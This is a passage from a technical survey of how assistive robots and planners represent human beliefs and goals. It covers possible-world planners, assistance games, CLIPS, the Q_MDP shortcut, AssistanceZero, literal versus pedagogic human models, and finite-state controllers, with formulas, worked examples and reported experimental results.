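The planner's list holds only one value per fact, so the planner treats the person as certain about everything. But somebody who leaves a robot alone with a pot and some salt is more likely to come back unsure whether it has added any. The planner in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* stores several *possible worlds*, one for each course of events that the person cannot rule out. It generates them by using the person's model of the robot to work out what the person thinks the robot might have done.

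Its main example has a red cube on one table, a white cube on another, and two boxes. Cubes from different tables must go into different boxes. While the person fetches the white cube, the robot puts the red one in box 1. As far as the person knows, the red cube could now be on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2, so the planner keeps four possible worlds. When the person returns, they can see that the cube is not on the table or in the robot's hand, and the planner deletes those two worlds. If the boxes are transparent, the person can also see which one holds the red cube. If they are opaque, two worlds remain, and the person does not know which box to put the white cube in.

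In the planner's model, the person acts only if the action is possible in every remaining world. The person can therefore ask about the boxes, or the robot can tell them that box 2 is empty. If there is a second cube on the robot's table, the robot can keep it until the person returns and then put it in box 1, which shows the person which box is in use. The 2023 planner would have had the robot speak as soon as the person came back, because it could represent an outdated belief but not uncertainty.

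The number of worlds grows quickly during an absence. If the robot has three choices at each step, there are nine possible sequences of actions after two steps and 81 after four. With two cubes and opaque boxes, planning took about 14 seconds. With three cubes, it took about 16 minutes when the robot could take up to two actions during the absence, and nearly three and a half hours when it could take up to four. The planner's developers recommend it for short face-to-face interactions.

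### Aiming for a particular belief

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, also represent a belief as a set of possibilities, but they use it for a different purpose. Their person watches a robot without acting. The person knows what the robot can do and which goals it might have, but not which of these is its real goal. The person's belief is the set of all states consistent with what they have observed, and it changes as follows:

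bᵢ₊₁ = { s′ : some action a leads from a state in bᵢ to s′, and O(a, s′) = oᵢ₊₁ }

The update takes every state the person considered possible, applies every action the robot could have taken, and keeps the results that would have produced the latest observation, oᵢ₊₁. The function O gives exactly one observation for each action and resulting state, although different actions can produce the same observation.

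Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot that manages a port. A supervisor learns when the robot loads a crate onto a ship or receives new cargo, but not which crates are involved. In a simplified version, the port starts with one red crate, and the new cargo is a single crate that could be blue or green. The robot has to load the red crate and take in the new one, in either order.

- If it loads first, the supervisor knows that the crate on the ship is red, because there was no other. The final belief contains two states, which differ only in the colour of the crate left in the port.
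- If it receives the new cargo first, the supervisor cannot tell which crate it then loads. The final belief contains four states, and the crate on the ship could be red, blue or green.

Both plans use the same two actions and leave the port in the same condition, but the supervisor learns what is on the ship only if loading comes first. To find such a plan, the planner searches over pairs of the real state and the person's belief. It accepts a plan only if the final real state satisfies the robot's true goal and the person's final belief is compatible with at most j of the possible goals. With j = 1, it accepts loading first and rejects the other order. The search prioritises steps that bring the robot closer to its goal while keeping the states the person considers possible far from the goals to be ruled out.

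Planners usually save time by discarding a second route to a state they have already reached. This is risky here because the discarded route might be the one that leaves the person with the right belief. The search tries this shortcut first and, if it finds no plan, repeats, comparing progressively more of the person's belief when it checks for duplicates.

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) presents an earlier version of the method and tests it on small standard planning problems, none with more than 43 basic facts. Finding a plan that revealed the goal took an average of 14 seconds in a storage task, 204 seconds in a block-stacking task and 383 seconds in a task about carrying objects between rooms. The paper also demonstrates the method on a real robot that has to show a person which ingredient it is adding to a recipe. The robot asks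 the person to pass the sugar, which gets their attention, so they see what it picks up next.

### Newer ways of keeping the record

The Toulouse planner's observation rule does not let a person learn by looking that something is absent. A person who thinks the pasta is in the next room will notice it if it is actually in the kitchen with them. But if they wrongly think it is in the kitchen, standing there and seeing no pasta does not change the planner's record of their belief. The rule copies only facts that belong to that place, so the robot has to tell them.

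Hu, Li and Xu (2024), in *Beyond Static Assumptions*, use a rule that closes this gap. In their model, people believe what they see and keep believing what they last saw unless they have evidence against it. If the person would be able to see a remembered fact were it still true, but does not see it, the planner drops the remembered value, and the pasta's location becomes "unknown". The approach grew out of *What you get is what you see* (2019), which covered knowledge but not false belief. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that computing time grows only polynomially with the depth of nesting in beliefs about beliefs.

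Their own addition handles things that change unobserved, such as the position of a falling ball. If a person saw an object at position 1, missed the next moment and then saw it at position 3, the model can infer that the person believes it passed through 2 and will go on to 4. The designer has to supply a rule for each kind of change.

Other recent systems need less hand-written knowledge. *Perspective-Shifted Neuro-Symbolic World Models* (2025) describes a navigating robot that learns its representation of beliefs from experience and then shifts it to another agent's point of view. *MindPower* has a vision-language model write out what the robot believes and what it thinks the person believes before choosing an action.

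The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) keeps two records of where objects are, its own and an estimate of the person's. It flags an object if the estimate has nothing of the same kind near the object's actual position. A language model then picks the flagged objects that matter for the person's task, and the robot mentions those. The designer does not have to write a full model of the task, but the robot relies on the language model's judgement instead of an exact comparison of next actions.

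### Degrees of belief and unreliable evidence

Neither a list with one value per fact nor a set of possible worlds can record Anna's probability of 0.8 that the mug is in the left-hand cupboard. The list would record that she thinks the mug is there, and the set would include both cupboards. Both would be the same if her probability were 0.55, but the Boltzmann policy would then have her open the left-hand cupboard first with probability 0.62 rather than 0.953.

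Unreliable evidence causes a similar problem. In the tiger game, where growls are 85% accurate, two growls from the left raise the probability that the tiger is there to about 0.97. But a growl can come from the left wherever the tiger is, so the set of states consistent with the evidence contains both sides however many growls are heard. A designer could make the set shrink by treating every growl as reliable, but then a single growl would leave only the wrong side in the set 15% of the time.

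## Inferring a distribution over goals and policies

The most common indirect method infers the person's goal without modelling their beliefs. The assistant predicts how someone with each possible goal would behave, then gives more weight to the goals that fit what the person does. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), for example, a robot arm shares control with a person who might want to open the oven, clean a plate or pour coffee. The robot infers which of several likely goals the person has and blends its movements with theirs.

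### The assistance game

Researchers often state this problem as an *assistance game*. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a person and a machine:

(S, Aₕ, Aᵣ, T, G, R, P₀, γ)

S, T and γ are as in an MDP, except that T depends on both players' actions. Aₕ and Aᵣ are the actions open to the person and the machine. G is the set of goals the person might have, and P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and goal. Both players see the state and each other's actions, but only the person knows the goal g. They receive the same reward R(s, aₕ, aᵣ; g), which depends on g, so both do better if the person reveals the goal and the machine learns it.

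Solving the whole game means finding the best pair of policies. Designers usually simplify it by fixing a model of the person, πₕ(aₕ | s, g), which gives the probability of each action in state s for someone with goal g. The machine then faces an ordinary POMDP whose state is the pair (s, g):

T′((s, g), aᵣ, (s′, g)) = Σ πₕ(aₕ | s, g) · T(s′ | s, aₕ, aᵣ)

The sum runs over the person's possible actions. The machine can see s, and g never changes, so its belief state only needs a probability for each goal. The person's actions serve as observations, and Bayes' rule gives

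P(g | history, aₕ) ∝ P(g | history) · πₕ(aₕ | s, g).

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) calls this POMDP a hidden-goal MDP and proves that finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as for POMDPs in general. The full game is harder still, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduces the computation needed to solve it by using the fact that the person has no uncertainty. For games that repeat many times, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms that approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable reward, and proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally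 intractable.

The model πₕ(aₕ | s, g) takes the real state as input, so it assumes that the person's beliefs about the world are true. If Anna opened the left-hand cupboard, where she wrongly thinks the mug is, an assistant with this model would conclude that she wants the bowl.

### How CLIPS infers a goal

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that learns from both actions and instructions. In one of its two test settings, a person on a grid wants one of four gems. Locked doors block the way to many of the gems, and each door needs a key of the same colour. The assistant can fetch keys and open doors but cannot pick up gems.

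CLIPS works as follows:

1. It lists the possible goals and gives them equal probability. In the gem game, it combines each of the four goals with four assumptions about how costly the person finds each action.
2. For each combination, it estimates Q(s, aₕ, aᵣ), which here is the expected *cost* of reaching the goal, so lower is better.
3. It turns these costs into a Boltzmann policy, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β · Q). The policy covers both players' actions, because CLIPS assumes that the person plans for the team and expects the assistant to do its part.
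4. After each action or instruction, it multiplies the weight of each combination by the probability of what the person did or said, and rescales.
5. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the combinations.

CLIPS averages over 33 values of β between 1/8 and 32, so β does not have to be known in advance. To find the probability of an instruction, it simulates the joint plan a few steps ahead and picks out the actions people are likely to mention, such as fetching a key. It forms possible commands from these actions and uses a language model to score how likely the person's words are given each command.

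An invented example with two goals shows the reweighting. The person wants either the blue gem or the green one, with equal probability. Stepping left leads to a total cost of 6 if they want blue and 8 if they want green, and stepping right reverses these costs. With β = 0.5, a person who wants blue steps left with probability

exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.731,

and one who wants green does so with probability 0.269. The person steps left and says, "Can you open the red door?" Suppose the plan for blue gives this request a probability of 0.3 and the plan for green gives it 0.1.

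| Goal | Before | Probability of stepping left | Probability of the request | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.3 | 0.110 | 0.891 |
| Green | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.109 |

There are two red doors. Door A leads only to the blue gem, and opening it leaves a cost of 6 if the person wants blue and 20 if they want green. Door B leads to both gems and leaves a cost of 7 either way. The expected costs are

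- door A: 0.891 × 6 + 0.109 × 20 ≈ 7.5
- door B: 0.891 × 7 + 0.109 × 7 = 7

The assistant opens door B, although door A is better for the more likely goal. CLIPS made the same kind of choice in a test problem with two red doors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a version that draws one goal at random from the distribution and follows the plan for it, and this version opened the riskier door in that problem 66% of the time.

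### Why the assistant must ignore its own actions as evidence

The assistant should multiply only by the probabilities of the other player's actions, because it chose its own actions without knowing the goal. An outside observer would be correct to multiply by the probabilities of both players' actions, which the joint policy provides.

Suppose the blue gem is behind a door that the assistant should open, and the green gem is in the open. The joint plan for blue has the assistant wait with probability 0.1, and the plan for green has it wait with probability 0.9. The assistant starts with even odds and waits because it is unsure. If it counted its own wait as evidence of the person's goal, its probability for green would rise to 0.9, and after a second wait to about 0.99, even if the person had done nothing. The assistant would then keep waiting because it thought the person needed no help.

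Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier work on cooperation made this mistake. CLIPS treats the assistant's actions as *interventions*, changes imposed from outside the model, and multiplies only by the probability of the person's action. The assistant's actions still affect the inference indirectly, because a change in the state, such as an opened door, changes what a person with each goal would do next.

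### The Q_MDP shortcut

Step 5 uses an approximation known as Q_MDP, which avoids solving the full POMDP. It rates each of the machine's actions by

Σ P(g) · Q_g(s, aₕ, aᵣ),

where Q_g is the expected cost if the assistant knows that the goal is g. The average covers the assistant's uncertainty about the goal now, but each Q_g assumes that there will be none from the next step on. An action that would reveal the goal therefore gets no credit for doing so.

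Suppose two doors are equally likely to be the one the person needs. Opening the right one leads to a total cost of 4, and opening the wrong one to a cost of 14. The assistant can also wait, which costs 1, or ask, which costs 1.5 and always gets a truthful answer.

| Action | Cost according to Q_MDP | Actual expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door now | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, then open a door | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
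| Ask, then open a door | 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 | 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 |

The calculation of the actual loss from waiting assumes that the person does nothing informative in the meantime. Q_MDP favours waiting because it scores actions as if the goal will be known at the next step, whether or not the assistant asks. If the person still reveals nothing, the assistant will wait again for the same reason. Fern and colleagues note that this shortcut often leads an assistant to do nothing when the goal is very uncertain. They also tried looking several steps ahead and tracking how the probabilities would change, which improved performance slightly but took much more computation.

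Waiting is sensible if the person's next few actions will reveal the goal anyway. *MindZero* (2026) describes a simulated building task in which an assistant that waits too long can give little help, but one that commits early to the wrong goal may have its work undone.

The shortcut can work well with real people. Fern and colleagues had 12 graduate students play a game in which they crossed a grid of 49 cells to collect wood, food or gold, opening doors between cells as they went. After each of the player's actions, an assistant could open a door for them. It predicted each player's moves with a Boltzmann policy that it adjusted to the routes players took. Two versions of the assistant each cut the number of actions players needed by more than half. Opening doors at random would have saved 25% of actions, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

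### How well CLIPS worked

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the gem game and 25 in VirtualHome, a simulated household where the tasks included laying the table. They compared it with versions that used only the person's actions or only their words, and with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that reads images. They also asked 100 people to watch gem problems and judge what the player wanted and how the assistant should help. The table gives results for the gem game.

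| | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was correct | Length of the joint plan, relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | not measured |
| Human judges | 0.67 | 0.83 | not measured |

In VirtualHome, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. In the gem game, the correlation between CLIPS and the human judges was 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for the choice of help.

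In these tests, the assistant stopped updating its probabilities after the instruction. When it kept updating, the actions-only version's plans were 15% longer than those of standard CLIPS, down from 68%. Instructions therefore matter most before the person has done much.

The human judges only watched, and CLIPS helped a simulated player that normally followed a joint plan for its goal, as CLIPS assumes. The rules of the gem game also let both players see the whole map. The results therefore show that CLIPS can infer what a well-informed person wants, but not what it does when someone is mistaken about where a key is.

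### Adding biases to the distribution

CLIPS can attribute a poor choice only to a low β or an unusual view of action costs. The assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) also accounts for systematic biases by keeping a joint distribution over what the person wants and how they are biased. It gives advice of the form "have you considered doing this?"

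The model of the person has two stages. The person first picks an action a from a Boltzmann policy, using Q-values computed from their own, possibly distorted, version of the problem. They then compare it with the suggested action a′ and switch with probability

exp(β₂ · [Q(a′) − Q(a)]) / (1 + exp(β₂ · [Q(a′) − Q(a)])),

where β₂ measures how reliably they make this comparison. If the two actions seem equally good, they switch half the time. When someone planning a day trip rejects a museum, they may dislike museums, or they may have an anchoring bias that makes them resist large changes to their route. The assistant gives more weight to both explanations and can separate them by suggesting a museum nearby. Its planner looks ahead to how the person's response would change the distribution, so, unlike Q_MDP, it gives credit to informative advice.

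In one experiment, a simulated manager decided how much of three products to make. The manager did not use the full range of possible demand but a single estimate:

estimated demand = mean + c × standard deviation

A positive c makes the manager optimistic and a negative c makes them pessimistic. If demand has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, a manager with c = 1 plans for 13. Over 20 runs, managers earned an average reward of 123.7 working alone and 185.5 with advice. The best baseline that learned the manager's preferences and then took over the decisions earned 165.6. A program that knew those preferences from the start earned 187.6. The assistant did significantly worse when De Peuter and Kaski fixed its assumption about the bias instead of letting it infer c.

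The simulated people behaved according to the assistant's own model of them, which made the task easier. Unlike the CLIPS model, this model allows a person to be wrong about demand, but it treats c as a permanent trait. A baker who ran out of croissants every morning would never revise their estimate of c, because the model has no rule for learning from experience.

### Learning a model of people from data

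A designer can also train a neural network on recordings of people instead of deriving their behaviour from goals and biases. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this for an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. Only the player sees the blueprint of the house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant cannot list the goals as CLIPS does. Instead, a network uses the history of the game to predict which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. The assistant uses both predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves before it acts.

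Laidlaw and colleagues needed simulated players to train the assistant, so they compared eight models of human players. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward. Three used *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to copy recorded actions. The other three used piKL, which plans ahead but favours actions to which a cloned model assigns high probability. The recordings covered 18 sessions with five people, and an expert human assistant helped in half of the sessions. The table shows both reward-based models, along with the behaviour cloning and piKL models trained on all the recordings. A lower prediction error means that the model gave higher probability to what people did.

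| Model of the player | Prediction error, playing alone | Prediction error, with an assistant | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based (PPO) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| Reward-based (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The reward-based models built too fast and predicted people poorly. The cloned model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated, and it built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose piKL because it built at about the right speed and the assistants trained with it also worked well with the other simulated players.

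The cloned models predicted people better when they could use the history of the game as well as its current state. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest this is partly because such a model can implicitly represent a *mixture* of policies. Suppose half of all players are skilled and place a block with probability 0.8 at each step, while the rest do so with probability 0.4. The best first prediction is 0.6. After the player places one block, the probability that they are skilled rises to two thirds, and the next prediction to 0.67. After a second block, the prediction is 0.72. A network trained on enough players can learn to make these adjustments without storing a probability for each type of player.

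With the piKL player, the finished assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert. The finished assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other excess blocks.

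The formal game assumes that the player knows the goal and the state, and the recorded players had the blueprint in front of them. A network trained on players with false beliefs could copy the resulting mistakes. But nothing in its memory would be labelled as the player's belief, so a planner could not look up what the player believes or work out directly how telling them something would change that belief.

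### People who act on what the machine has inferred

The models so far assume that people do not choose their actions to teach the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person can sometimes do better by choosing actions that teach. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. The robot initially assigns equal probability to every paperclip value from 0 to 1, with the staple worth the remainder.

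- If the person makes two paperclips, they earn 1.04. The robot infers that a paperclip is worth between 0.5 and 1 and makes 90 of them, which are worth 46.8 to the person.
- If the person makes one of each, they earn only 1. The robot infers that they value the items equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The person loses 0.04 on their own work and gains 3.2 from the robot's. A *literal* person would make two paperclips, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions partly for what they teach the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a *pragmatic* robot assumes they are pedagogic.

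Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is safer for a robot to assume that a person is literal or pedagogic when it does not know which. Suppose a person is equally likely to allow or forbid walking on the grass, and shows the robot a route along the pavement. A literal person who allows it would take the grass or the pavement equally often, so a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability two thirds. A pedagogic person who allows it would always walk on the grass to make this clear, so a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, is certain that the grass is forbidden. This certainty is unjustified if the person is literal.

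Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game with shared rewards, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal person. The proof has three steps. Writing U(person, robot) for the shared reward,

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic).

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds in the best way to the person it assumes. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.

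They then used data from 60 people who had demonstrated routes across coloured tiles, some of which could reduce their score. Some participants were only trying to score well, while others also had to teach a learner which colours were safe. The literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately even from those who were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people differ, and the pedagogic model better described only 70% of the participants asked to teach.

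A model that predicts people's actions better does not necessarily infer their goals better. It may be more accurate on actions that only one goal could explain, where the goal is already clear, but less accurate on ambiguous actions, where the robot needs the model to infer the goal.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, make the case for the pragmatic robot. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible shape, here called the double, needs both new blocks at the side. The other, the mixed shape, needs one at the side and one on top. A literal person who wants the double always places their block at the side, while one who wants the mixed shape does so half the time. If the robot's initial probability for the double is b, then after a block at the side a literal robot raises it to

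2b / (1 + b).

When b is below one third, the result is below one half, so the robot puts its block on top. A person who wants the double then cannot get it, however rationally they act. A pedagogic person can avoid this problem if the robot is pragmatic. They place their block on top whenever they want the mixed shape, which is no worse for them, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that they want the double.

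With b = 0.2 and perfectly rational people, the pairs would build the wrong shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 20% | 40% |
| Pedagogic person | 20% | 0% |

The pragmatic robot does worse with literal people because half of those who want the mixed shape place their block at the side, and the robot then builds the double. Lazarski and Fisac argue that pragmatic robots still give people more control, and in this example a person who knows the convention can always get the shape they want. They support their argument with proofs and calculations, which do not show how many people would work out the convention. Their guarantee also applies only to games in which every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty.

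Unlike CLIPS, this model includes the belief about the robot that a pedagogic person acts on. However, it assumes that the person knows the robot's initial probabilities and can calculate exactly how the robot will update them. The planner can therefore use its own calculation instead of separately estimating what the person thinks it has inferred. The model also still assumes that the person is right about the physical world.

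## Building the person's expectations into their value function

A person's actions often depend on what they expect others to do. For example, a person will go to a broken machine if they expect a robot to meet them there, but may try something else if they doubt it will come. A planner can store this expectation as a belief and update it, or it can compute the person's Q-values as if the expectation were true and keep only those values.

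Both You and colleagues' paper and *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) build the person's expectations into the Q-values, but they make nearly opposite assumptions. In You and colleagues' model, the person expects the robot to cooperate, while in Heitzig and Potham's, the person prepares for the worst that the robot might still do.

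### A person who plans for the robot too

To predict a collaborator, a robot has to know what they expect of it. But what they should expect depends on the robot's policy, which the planner has not yet computed. You and colleagues break this circle by asking what the person would do if they could also control the robot. On that temporary assumption, the two form a single decision-maker with access to both sets of observations, and a standard POMDP solver can compute Q(b, aₕ, aᵣ) for every belief b and pair of actions. A Boltzmann policy then gives a probability to each pair:

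f(aₕ, aᵣ | b) = exp(Q(b, aₕ, aᵣ) / T) / Σ exp(Q(b, a′ₕ, a′ᵣ) / T)

Here T = 1/β is a temperature, so a higher T means a more erratic person. Summing f over the robot's actions gives the probability of each human action, and summing it over the human's actions gives the behaviour the person expects from the robot.

The planner then drops the assumption of control. The modelled person now sees only their own observations and has to guess what the robot did:

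b′(s′) ∝ Σ P(aᵣ | b) · Oₕ(s′, a, oₕ) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The first sum runs over the robot's actions, a stands for both agents' actions together, and T(s, a, s′) is the transition function. The expectation P(aᵣ | b) comes from the Q-values, so the planner never has to estimate it separately.

Splitting the joint policy into a separate policy for each agent loses some coordination. Suppose it is worth 10 for the person and the robot to meet at either the left-hand or the right-hand machine, and nothing if they fail to meet. With T = 2.5, they meet with probability 0.98 under the joint policy. Under the separate policies, each goes left half the time, so a modelled person who goes left expects the robot to be there only half the time.

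### How a node replaces a belief

A person can hold infinitely many different beliefs, so You and colleagues compile the model into a finite-state controller, whose nodes serve as the person's memory. The program builds it as follows:

1. It creates a node for the person's initial belief, with the action probabilities that follow from that belief.
2. It picks the unprocessed node with the highest value, weighted by the probability of reaching it.
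3. For each action the person might take there and each observation they might then make, it computes their next belief.
4. If no existing node has a belief within a distance ε of the new one, and the controller is below its maximum size, it creates a new node. Otherwise it uses the existing node with the closest belief. In both cases it adds a transition to that node.
5. If the person considers an observation impossible, it adds a transition from the node back to itself.
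6. It returns to step 2 until it has processed every node.

The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The finished controller runs without updating beliefs, and *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that this is true of controllers in general.

Besides the person's current node n, the robot's planning state contains the physical state s and the robot's latest observation. The probability of moving to s′, n′ and oᵣ is

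Σ ψ(n, aₕ) · T(s, a, s′) · O(s′, a, (oₕ, oᵣ)) · η(n, aₕ, oₕ, n′),

summed over the person's possible actions and observations. This has the same form as the prediction step in an interactive POMDP. The node n takes the place of the person's belief, ψ gives the action probabilities, and the transition function η replaces Bayes' rule. You and colleagues remark that they could have presented their planner as an interactive POMDP, and avoided this mainly to keep the notation simple.

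The planner represents uncertainty about what the person wants by building one controller for each possible objective and combining them into one large controller. The probability of starting in each controller is the initial probability of its objective, and no transitions connect the controllers. The robot can therefore find an objective's current probability by summing the probabilities of the nodes in that objective's controller.

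This design therefore represents the person's aims indirectly and uses a memory that stands in for their beliefs. It can represent a mistaken person, because the planner can pair a node built for the belief that the mug is probably on the left with a state in which it is on the right.

### What merging nearby beliefs discards

Merging similar beliefs loses little reward if a machine will follow the controller. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best achievable reward changes continuously with the belief, so treating two similar beliefs as one does limited harm. The method still needs a small merging threshold to get close to the best policy.

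A planner that uses the controller to predict someone else has another problem, because two beliefs can have the same value and still lead to different actions. In the kitchen example, Anna expects the same reward whether she believes the mug is in the left-hand cupboard with probability 0.55 or 0.45, but she opens that cupboard first with probability 0.62 in the first case and 0.38 in the second.

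Merging can also erase evidence that builds up slowly. Suppose Anna starts with a belief of 0.8 that the mug is on the left and hears a series of faint noises, each with probability 0.4 if the mug is on the right and 0.3 if it is on the left. The first noise lowers her belief to 0.75, a distance of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. With ε = 0.15, the program merges the two beliefs, so each noise leads back to the starting node. After eight noises, Bayes' rule would put her belief at 0.29 and her probability of opening the left-hand cupboard at about 0.11, but the controller still gives that probability as 0.953.

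The transitions in step 5 cause a different error. You and colleagues add them so that the controller keeps working whatever the robot does, but they make the modelled person ignore surprises. If Anna were certain that the mug was in the left cupboard and found it empty, the controller would stay at the same node, so she would be just as likely to open that cupboard again.

### The repair task

You et al. tested the planner in a simulated workshop of four by three cells. Two devices in the top corners are broken, and a third needs maintenance. The robot can do the maintenance alone. To repair a broken device, the person has to fetch a component from a toolbox, and the person and robot then have to perform the repair at the device at the same time. The person can see only their own cell, so they often do not know where the robot is. The robot can see the person's position.

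The task has 2,304 states: twelve positions for each agent, eight combinations of device conditions, and whether the person is holding a component. It has 49 pairs of actions and 5,400 pairs of observations. The person prefers to repair either the left-hand or the right-hand device first, and the robot initially treats the two preferences as equally likely.

A controller needs enough nodes to cover the whole task. With T = 0.3 and at most 50 nodes, the controller for the person who prefers the left covered only 13 steps, but the task takes 15. With 100 nodes, the two controllers covered 22 and 18 steps. Controllers for more erratic people need more nodes, because the program has to follow more actions from each node and so reaches the limit after covering fewer steps.

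For the main comparison, You and colleagues generated 50 simulated people for each preference, using T = 0.5. The table shows how often the robot and the person completed the task, first with simulated people whose preferences were chosen at random and later with real people.

| Temperature of the robot's model | Nodes in the two controllers | Success with simulated people | Success with real people |
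|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 and 23 | 14% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 200 and 200 | 71% | not tested |
| 0.3 | 400 and 400 | 79% | not tested |
| 0.3 | 600 and 443 | 79% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 200 and 200 | 53% | not tested |
| 0.5 | 400 and 400 | 83% | not tested |
| 0.5 | 600 and 600 | 87% | 75% |

Robots that planned for one particular simulated person of each preference succeeded only 3% of the time across the whole group. A robot that assumed the person would follow a jointly computed plan never succeeded. The model with T = 0.5 did best with simulated people, who were generated at that same temperature.

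Planning took about 38 minutes on a laptop for the larger model with T = 0.3 and 108 minutes for the one with T = 0.5. Building the controllers took around nine tenths of this time or more. *Probabilistic Decision-Making Models for Multi-Agent Systems and Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, 2023) adds a version that chooses the robot's action at each step as it goes along. This version needs only a simulator of the task, so it can handle larger problems.

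### Ten real players

Ten people then played the task as a computer game, with eight rounds per robot for three robots and at most 30 steps per round. Players often forgot to pick up a component and had to go back for it. The robot whose model had T = 0 did not allow for this and got stuck. Three players never completed the task with it, and nobody chose it as their favourite. The other two robots usually recovered from these mistakes.

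The model with T = 0.3 succeeded in about 65 of 80 rounds and the model with T = 0.5 in about 60, a difference too small to show which temperature fits people better. Six players preferred the robot with T = 0.3, and four preferred the one with T = 0.5.

The real players could see the whole workshop, unlike the person in the robot's model, so they had no reason to hold false beliefs about where the robot was or which device was broken. The test shows that allowing for many possible actions makes a robot more tolerant of mistakes, but not whether the nodes are a good substitute for real people's beliefs.

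### A value function for every goal

Heitzig and Potham propose a robot that tries to increase people's *power*, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of goals. The robot computes a separate value function and policy for each possible goal and treats all the goals alike, rather than estimating which one a person has. This resembles an indirect representation whose weights never change.

Three equations define the model of the person. For a person h with goal g,

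(1) Q(s, g, aₕ) = Σ μ(a₋ₕ | s, g) · min Σ T(s, a, s′) · [U(s′, g) + γ · V(s′, g)]

(2) π(aₕ | s, g) = ν · π⁰(aₕ | s, g) + (1 − ν) · exp(β · Q(s, g, aₕ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, g, a′ₕ))

(3) V(s, g) = Σ π(aₕ | s, g) · Q(s, g, aₕ)

In equation 1, a₋ₕ stands for the other people's actions, and μ is the probability the person assigns to each combination of them. The minimum runs over Aᵣ(s), the set of actions still open to the robot. U is 1 if the new state attains the goal and 0 otherwise. For each combination of the other people's actions, the equation takes the robot's least helpful response, then averages the resulting chances of success, weighted by μ. In equation 2, the person follows a habitual policy π⁰ with probability ν, and otherwise deliberates, following a Boltzmann policy. Equation 3 averages the Q-values to give the person's own estimate of their chance of attaining the goal, with later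 success counting for less.

Suppose a driver expects oncoming traffic to keep right with probability 0.95 and cannot reach their destination after a collision. Without discounting, driving on the right has a Q-value of 0.95 and driving on the left 0.05. With β = 5, a driver who always deliberates drives on the right with probability 0.989. If they instead drive on the right out of habit one time in five and deliberate otherwise, the probability is 0.991. The expectation μ can differ from state to state, but the model has no rule for revising it after the driver sees how others drive.

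The robot also estimates the person's chances, using its actual policy and its predictions of other people's actions. The person acts on the cautious estimate, while the robot uses its own estimate to judge what those actions will achieve. The model can therefore represent someone who is wrong about how others will behave, although in this version everyone knows the physical state.

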